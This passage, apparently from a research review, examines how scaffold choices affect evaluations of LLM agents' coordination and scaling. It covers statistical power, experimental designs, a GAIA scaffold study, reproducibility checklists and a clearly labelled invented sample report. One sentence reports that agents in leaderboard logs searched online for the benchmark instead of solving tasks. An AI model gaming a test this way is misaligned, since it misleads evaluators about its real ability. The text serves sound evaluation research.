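If the 50 runs were independent, the standard error would be 6.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 13 points either way. But the runs are ten attempts at each of five recipes, and attempts at the same recipe tend to turn out alike. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the standard error rises to 11.4 points. The 50 runs then provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. In the extreme case, where a model always succeeds at some recipes and always fails at others, the standard error is about 21 points.

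The larger errors apply to claims about recipes in general, so an evaluator who cares only about these five recipes can ignore the variation between them. Comparing two scaffolds on the same recipes also removes part of that variation, because a hard recipe is hard with both. It removes all of it only if changing the scaffold affects every recipe in the same way. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates an 84% probability that the relative difficulty of tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models.

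To allow for this, an evaluator can draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the runs of each task together, and recalculate the slopes many times. The spread of the recalculated slopes shows how uncertain the original estimates are. This method is unreliable with only five tasks, so 50 tasks with one run each are usually more informative than five tasks with ten runs each.

Detecting an interaction, meaning a difference between scaffolds that changes with model size, takes the most data. With 50 independent runs per score and success rates near 64%, the difference between two scaffolds for one model has a standard error of 9.6 points. Comparing that difference between a small model and a large one combines four scores, which raises the standard error to 13.6 points. Detecting a 20-point difference between two scaffolds four times in five takes about 90 runs per score, while detecting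 a 20-point interaction equally often takes about 180. Because the interaction uses four scores instead of two, it takes about 720 runs in total, compared with about 180 for the simple difference.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) shows the problem in an experiment on whether models follow banking rules. It tested four models with five scaffolds, using 156 cases for each combination, or 3,120 in all. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, ranked first of the four with a scaffold that reviewed its answers, following the rules in 93.6% of cases, but last, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's policy. Changing the scaffold clearly affected this model (*p* < 0.001) and had no detectable effect on deepseek-v4.1-flash (*p* = 0.92). Concluding that the scaffold matters more for the first model requires a direct test of the interaction, which gave *p* = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

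*What Does a Harness Buy?* reports similar limits for programming tasks. An evaluation with 45 tasks detects a difference of about 12 points between scaffolds only half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

The gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds needs particular care, because it can never be negative and noise tends to widen it. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had a standard error of 6.8 points, the best would still beat the worst by about 11 points on average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how safely six models behaved with four scaffolds, and the gaps averaged 6.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 27.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. Such a large difference suggests that some models are more sensitive to the scaffold than others, but part of each gap would remain even if the scaffold had no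 effect.

### Can a cheaper design answer the question?

Testing every combination of scaffold choices quickly requires many runs. Five choices with two options each give 32 scaffolds. Running each scaffold 50 times with each of four models takes 6,400 runs at each level of difficulty.

| Design | Scaffolds | Runs with four models | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 32 | 6,400 | Nothing |
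| A balanced half | 16 | 3,200 | Effects that need three or more choices at once |
| Full script, five versions with one choice removed, and open | 7 | 1,400 | Most effects of combinations |
| The same seven with only the smallest and largest models | 7 | 700 (two models) | Also the shape of the trend |

The balanced half contains each choice, and each pair of choices, equally often. It can separate their effects as long as combinations of three or more choices have no additional effect. The cheapest design is useful as a first pass. If the difference between the smallest and largest model barely changes across seven scaffolds, the evaluator may stop there. If it changes a great deal with one or two of them, the evaluator can spend the remaining money on more runs with those scaffolds and test the middle-sized models with them too.

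Choosing which combinations to leave out based on convenience is riskier. If the evaluator runs the small models only with a simple scaffold and the large models only with an elaborate one, no regression can separate the effect of model size from the effect of the scaffold.

Adding tasks instead of scaffolds saves less than one might expect. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark can't exceed the following limit, however many tasks the evaluator adds:

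$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_A}$$

Here σ<sub>M</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variation between models that persists across scaffolds, σ<sub>MA</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variation from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and *n*<sub>A</sub> is the number of scaffolds. If the two kinds of variation are equal, the limit on reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. On the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web, infinitely many tasks would raise the estimated reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

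Money saved on tasks can therefore pay for other kinds of variety. The researchers estimate that 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would cost $8,144 and rank models with a reliability of about 0.71, while the complete set costs more than $47,000.

### A registered test: Scaffold Effects on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) followed most of these steps and registered four predictions before collecting the data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each.

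The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between thinking and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model takes three roles in turn to plan, carry out the plan and check the answer. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the harder questions (Level 2), excluding attempts affected by a software error.

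| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The top-scoring model is different with each scaffold. Opus scores 28 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct, the largest difference between scaffolds for any one model. Starace had predicted that at least one model's scores on the easier questions would differ by 10 points or more between scaffolds, and Haiku's differed by more than 20.

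The 28-point gap excludes the 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with Planner-Actor-Rater that were ended by the software error. Excluding them assumes Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The true gap is probably between the two, unless the error happened to affect the easier questions.

Starace also predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. A regression like the one above, with each model as its own category, confirmed that the scaffold affects the models differently (*p* < 0.0001), but the differences did not follow the predicted pattern. Within the Claude family, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions shrank with capability, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap was 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. Starace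 concludes that sensitivity will not necessarily shrink as models improve.

Differences in the scaffolds' tools make this conclusion less secure. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effect of the tools with that of the scaffold's structure, and that comparing the two scaffolds with planners avoids this problem.

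In that comparison, the differences on the harder questions are 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, a pattern much closer to the original prediction. Gemini, one of the strongest models, doesn't fit the prediction, because it did 11 points better with planner-then-executor, the scaffold that hurt Haiku. These opposite effects are the best evidence in the study that the right scaffold depends on the model, because the tools were the same and both confidence intervals exclude zero.

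GPT-5.5's gap on the harder questions is 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 13.2. This kind of gap can't be negative, so its interval will almost always exclude zero. Starace treats the result as borderline because the interval only narrowly excludes zero. All three direct comparisons between scaffolds for GPT-5.5 are compatible with no difference.

GAIA tests whether a system can solve a task, not whether independent agents can coordinate. In Planner-Actor-Rater, one model plays all three scripted roles and works from a shared record of the task. This scaffold clearly beat ReAct on the harder questions with the Claude models, but not with Gemini or GPT-5.5. These results don't show how any of the models would work with an unfamiliar partner, so the study is useful here mainly for its method.

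### Coding agents and leaderboards

Other comparisons of single agents differ on how much the scaffold matters. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models with three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds. Qwen 3.6 Plus led MiniMax M2.5 by 10 points with Goose and by 4 with the other two scaffolds, a difference of three tasks. The scaffold had a clear effect on token use, which a test that records only success would not detect. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

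Larger reversals also occur. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beats GPT on a set of command-line tasks with one scaffold and loses with three others, by as much as 30 points.

Gundlach and colleagues compared 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models with more than one scaffold. On GAIA, the model rankings under two scaffolds had a Kendall's τ of 0.17, so about 58% of model pairs kept their order. After allowing for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. But most scaffolds on the leaderboard appear with only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from the benchmark's. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyses data from the same leaderboard with a different method and finds that neither models nor scaffolds clearly have the larger effect.

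*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a larger collection of benchmarks. Its estimated effects span a range 5.2 times as wide for eight models as for four scaffolds. But the regression has no term for the interaction between model and scaffold, so a scaffold that helped half the models and hurt the other half equally would seem to have no effect. These studies also include different models and scaffolds, and a study with one very weak model or one badly built scaffold will make that factor look more important.

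### What the analysis can't settle

A difference between slopes doesn't show which slope is right. Gundlach and colleagues suggest choosing the scaffold according to the purpose of the evaluation. To predict performance in use, the evaluator should test the scaffold that people will use. To measure a model's best performance, the evaluator should try several scaffolds and take the highest score. This second approach requires equal effort for every model, since a model tested with ten scaffolds has more chances of a high score by luck than a model tested with two.

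Neither rule fits independently developed agents very well. Nobody knows which scaffold an unfamiliar partner will have, and the best script for a pair is of little use if only one agent has it. An open variant is closer to that situation, but someone still has to choose its wording.

Averaging the slopes doesn't avoid the decision. In the example with four models, the average slope is about 12 points per doubling. Adding two more variants of the full script with the same slope would raise it to about 16 without any change in the models. An average describes scaffolds in general only if the tested scaffolds are a fair sample of them, and evaluators usually test the ones they already have.

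The analysis also cannot measure the effect of choices that nobody varied. Starace turned off extended reasoning for all five models, although the registered plan was to use it. This kept the comparison fair, but the results may not apply to models that reason at length. In Cat and Dog, more reasoning made some models much better at coordinating and others worse.

Evaluators also rarely vary how much effort they put into a scaffold. Starace notes that METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the rest. If evaluators tune a scaffold on their largest model, the smaller ones may do worse for that reason alone. Every variant in a sensitivity analysis could share this bias, in which case the slopes would agree but all be too steep.

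## What must be reported so that others can reproduce a coordination result?

A score in a coordination test depends on both the model and the scaffold, so reproducing it requires the details of both. Small rules, such as how often an agent may retry an invalid command, are the easiest to leave out, but they can change the result.

### Rerunning the code and retesting the finding

Reproducing a result can mean rerunning the original code with the same prompts and models to check whether the score is the same. It can also mean testing the same finding with a scaffold that someone else has written, and a result can pass one of these tests but fail the other.

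In *Collab-Overcooked*, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 64% of 50 runs at the easiest level. A researcher who reran the code and got a similar score would confirm that result but wouldn't learn whether the model does as well with other prompts. If the runs are independent, a score of 50% wouldn't contradict the original, because two batches of 50 can easily differ by as much as 19 points by chance.

*The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* describes a test in which the researchers kept the same kitchen environment but changed the instructions. The trend broke down without instructions on how to collaborate, but the original scores could all still be correct.

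If a rerun fails, the likely causes are a missing setting, a mistake in the code, a changed model or chance, whereas a finding that fails with a new scaffold may be narrower than its authors thought. A report needs to include the exact files for a rerun and an explanation of what each part of the scaffold was for, so that researchers building a new one know what they can change without changing the task.

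### The checklist

| What to report | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| The full prompt for every role, including error messages | A single sentence about the partner can change how an agent plays |
| Who acts when, and what each agent has seen by then | This decides whether agents have to predict each other or can just react |
| Every limit, whether the agents know about it, and what happens when they reach it | A tight limit can turn slow agreement into failure |
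| Rules for parsing, checking and retrying commands | Formatting errors can look like poor coordination |
| What the scaffold keeps in memory and what it drops | An agent may break an agreement that it can no longer see |
| Model versions, dates of the runs, sampling settings and reasoning effort | The same model name may later refer to a different model, and settings affect behaviour |
| Which models played together, and in which roles | A pair's score can change when the partners swap roles |
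| The number of tasks, and of runs per task | Ten attempts at five tasks reveal less about new tasks than one attempt at fifty |
| Transcripts, and code at a fixed version | Readers can check how the scaffold really worked and why runs failed |

A prompt is most useful when reported as a complete example of what the model received, with the blanks filled in. Summaries lose details that may matter. The chef's prompt in *Collab-Overcooked* mentions that the teammate is "also a large language model agent". Few people would include that in a summary, but in Cat and Dog, telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy almost stopped it from choosing the safe option.

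Even a precise description can differ from the code. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that discuss a problem and then decide jointly. The text limits a discussion to six rounds, but the pseudocode counts rounds from zero up to and including the limit, so anyone who rebuilt the test from it with a limit of six would give the agents seven. The published code would settle which is right if the paper identifies the exact version it used. A link to a repository isn't enough, because the files there can change.

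### What a claim about scaling needs

A paper that claims scores rise with model size needs to report a result for every combination of model and scaffold, because an average across scaffolds can hide a trend that exists with only one of them. It also needs to report a confidence interval for the slope of score against model size under each scaffold.

Researchers should also list the scaffolds they tried and dropped. Suppose five scaffolds all have the same true slope, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.16 in log-odds per doubling of model size. The steepest of the five estimates will exceed the true slope by about 0.19 on average. Someone who reports only that scaffold will exaggerate the trend, even if every run was fair. Researchers should also name the model they used while adjusting the prompts.

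Finally, the claim should name its limits, as in "Success rose with model size with the three scaffolds tested".

### How complete is the reporting of Collab-Overcooked?

The table applies the checklist to the early version of *Collab-Overcooked* and its appendix.

| Item | What the paper or appendix gives | What is missing there |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The chef's rules, actions and input and output formats | The assistant's version, and the prompts for memory and reflection |
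| Turn order and shared information | The speaking procedure, and the state of the kitchen that both agents see | |
| Limits | The time limit, with tests of alternatives on two models | The maximum number of message rounds and of retries |
| Checking and retries | The kinds of invalid action, and how error messages return to the model | What happens after the last failed attempt |
| Memory | A log of successful actions, and lessons from invalid ones | How far back the log goes |
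| Models | Dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and sampling settings for most open models | Sampling settings for closed models and DeepSeek, a dated version of o1-mini, and dates of the runs |
| Pairings and roles | Fixed roles for the chef and the assistant, with one model behind both | |
| Tasks and runs | Five recipes per level and ten runs per recipe | Uncertainty on the success rates |
| Transcripts and code | Excerpts from four cases, and the address of a public repository | Complete transcripts, and a fixed version of the code |

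The appendix refers readers to the repository for the remaining prompts. The abstract of the published version of *Collab-Overcooked* lists the environments, the 30 tasks and the evaluation package as available there, but doesn't mention transcripts. The missing limits should also be in the code, although a reader would still need to know that those values were used to produce the published scores.

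The retry limit is probably the most important omission when a paper makes a claim about model size. In the five-handoff example, the small model followed the format 50% of the time and the large one 95%. At those rates, the large model's lead at a single handoff is 45 points with one attempt, about 12 with three and 3 with five. Someone who had to guess the limit could therefore find a very different trend with model size.

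The length of the memory is also unclear, because the prompt describes the log only as a record of actions from "recent time steps". In a long recipe, an agent with a short log might repeat a step it had already done.

Complete transcripts would help explain two success rates, 2.18% and 6.18%, that are impossible with 50 runs. More importantly, transcripts would show whether o1-mini did so badly above level 1 because it planned poorly, misunderstood its partner or wrote commands that the program rejected.

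Still, the paper reports its prompts in unusual detail, and its evidence for a trend with model size comes from Qwen2.5 and Llama3.1. Both have public weights, and the paper gives their sampling settings, so other researchers can rerun the most relevant experiments even after the hosted models are no longer available.

### An example of a limited claim

The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026 has 180 tasks. In one task, two agents design a menu, but each knows only some of the ingredients in stock and some of the guests' preferences. In another, three agents divide up jobs that need different resources, and one of them, the leader, makes the final decision. Every agent has the same four-part scaffold, which estimates the situation, proposes a plan, decides whether to accept the current proposal and, if not, writes a message.

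In their limitations section, the researchers describe the scores as "representative performance under the evaluated scaffold", not a complete account of each model. They say different prompts, agent designs or tools might change the results. They also list what they didn't vary extensively because of cost, including the choice of partners, sampling settings and discussion length.

Their own results justify the caution. They ran each model with and without two mathematical tools, one of which finds the best plan for the situation as the agent understands it. The table gives scores for dividing up jobs, as a percentage of the best possible reward, with standard errors.

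| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 ± 2.8 | 76.1 ± 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 ± 5.6 | 80.6 ± 4.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.2 ± 3.0 | 60.0 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 47.3 ± 5.9 |

GPT-5.1 leads DeepSeek by 27 points without tools, but DeepSeek is slightly ahead when both have them, by a margin that could be chance. The gap between the two Qwen models, which have almost the same total number of parameters, falls from 49 points without tools to 13 with them.

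The same tools didn't help every model equally, because some models didn't use the tools' answers. The last plan that the tool gave GPT-5.1's agents would have scored 96.7 on average, but they never submitted exactly that plan. Readers couldn't tell this from the score and the fact that tools were available, which is a good reason to publish transcripts.

Wang and colleagues also give dated versions of both OpenAI models, the temperature and the limit on rounds, and they state that each model played with copies of itself. They turned off the models' internal reasoning to make token use fairer, so the results may not apply to the same models with reasoning on. The main weakness is that they conclude that current agents are not yet reliable at this kind of collaboration without repeating there that the evidence comes from one scaffold. Many readers will see the conclusion and miss the limitations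 section, where this restriction appears, so it belongs in the same sentence as the claim.

### What existing guidance requires

General guidance on evaluating agents covers much of what must be reported, but not the parts specific to coordination. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether a task requires the ability it is supposed to test, whether the scoring identifies success correctly, and whether researchers report their methods and uncertainty openly. In one of their examples, an agent that did nothing scored 38% on a set of airline customer-service tasks. A similar check for a coordination test could replace one partner with a program that does nothing. But the checklist is designed for one agent and its environment, and doesn't cover reporting who played with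 whom or who spoke first.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is a shared system for running evaluations rather than a list of requirements. It records cost as well as accuracy, and its developers published the logs of more than 20,000 runs. In logs, they found agents that had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Its benchmarks test single agents, although one includes a simulated customer.

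The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* in January 2026. This voluntary guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. It addresses language-model evaluations in general, not specifically those of teams of agents.

An evaluator could follow any of these and still leave out turn order, role assignments or what partners can see of each other's plans, all of which need to be reported for a coordination test.

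### Models that change, costs and private scaffolds

A company that hosts a model can change or withdraw it at any time, and dated versions help only while the company keeps them available. Including at least one model with public weights makes part of the experiment repeatable for longer. Researchers still need to report the software that ran that model and any compression of its weights, since both can affect its output.

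Cost limits how many scaffolds a researcher can test. Collab-Overcooked needs 300 runs per model, and each request has a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. If a run takes 40 requests, one model processes 24 million prompt tokens, and each extra scaffold tested on four models adds 96 million. This is a fair reason to test fewer scaffolds and make a narrower claim, but not to leave out prompts and settings, which already exist as files. Publishing transcripts can save money, because others can try a new scoring method without running the models again, though a new scaffold still needs new runs.

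Companies may also want to keep their scaffolds private. Outsiders can't rerun a test that uses a private scaffold, but they can check the finding with their own scaffold if the company describes the task, the limits and the information each agent had. The company could also let an independent evaluator run the private version, or publish a second score with an open scaffold. If the finding appears only with the private scaffold, the claim should be about the company's product, not the models in it.

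### A short report on an invented experiment

A report can cover the whole checklist in about a page if the prompts and transcripts are in a repository. All the details in this sample report are invented, and the success rates come from the earlier example with four models and three scaffolds.

> With two scripted scaffolds, larger models from one family completed more warehouse orders in pairs. Without a script, there was no clear trend. These findings apply to the three scaffolds tested, to pairs of identical models and to this task.
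>
> One agent has the order list, and the other can reach the shelves. Each pair attempted each of the 50 orders once with each scaffold, for a total of 600 runs between 1 and 9 September 2026. The models were the 4B, 8B, 16B and 32B versions of one open-weight family, all released on 3 March 2026. The temperature was 0.7, top-p was 1, and extended reasoning was off.
>
> The agent with the list writes first, and the two then alternate. The scaffold keeps the full conversation in memory, and each agent sees all of it. Each also sees its own area, but not its partner's area or plans. The agents know that they can exchange 30 messages of up to 300 tokens each. The scaffold cuts off longer messages, and a pair that hasn't delivered the order after 30 messages fails. Pairs ran out of messages in 3% of runs with the full script and 22% of runs with the open scaffold.
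>
> If the parser can't read a command, the agent sees the error and gets one more attempt. After a second error, it loses its turn. The 4B model lost at least one turn in 31% of its runs, and the 32B model in 4%.
>
> The full script names a leader, describes a workflow and includes sample requests. The short script only names a leader. The open scaffold does none of these. All three explain the rules, the goal and the format for commands.
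>
> | Scaffold | 4B | 8B | 16B | 32B | Log-odds per doubling (95% interval) |
> |---|---|---|---|---|---|
> | Full script | 20% | 40% | 64% | 82% | 0.97 (0.66 to 1.28) |
> | Short script | 16% | 28% | 44% | 56% | 0.64 (0.35 to 0.93) |
> | Open | 14% | 24% | 18% | 22% | 0.13 (−0.20 to 0.46) |
>
> The intervals treat runs as independent. The slope is 0.84 lower with the open scaffold than with the full script (95% interval 0.39 to 1.29). The difference between the two scripts could be due to chance.
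>
> We dropped two other scaffolds after a pilot with 10 orders. One required a stricter command format, which the 4B model rarely got right, and would probably have made the trend steeper. The other allowed only 10 messages, and almost every pair ran out of messages. We adjusted the prompts using the 8B model only. The repository contains the pilot results, the prompts for both roles, all 600 transcripts and the code, at version 1.2.
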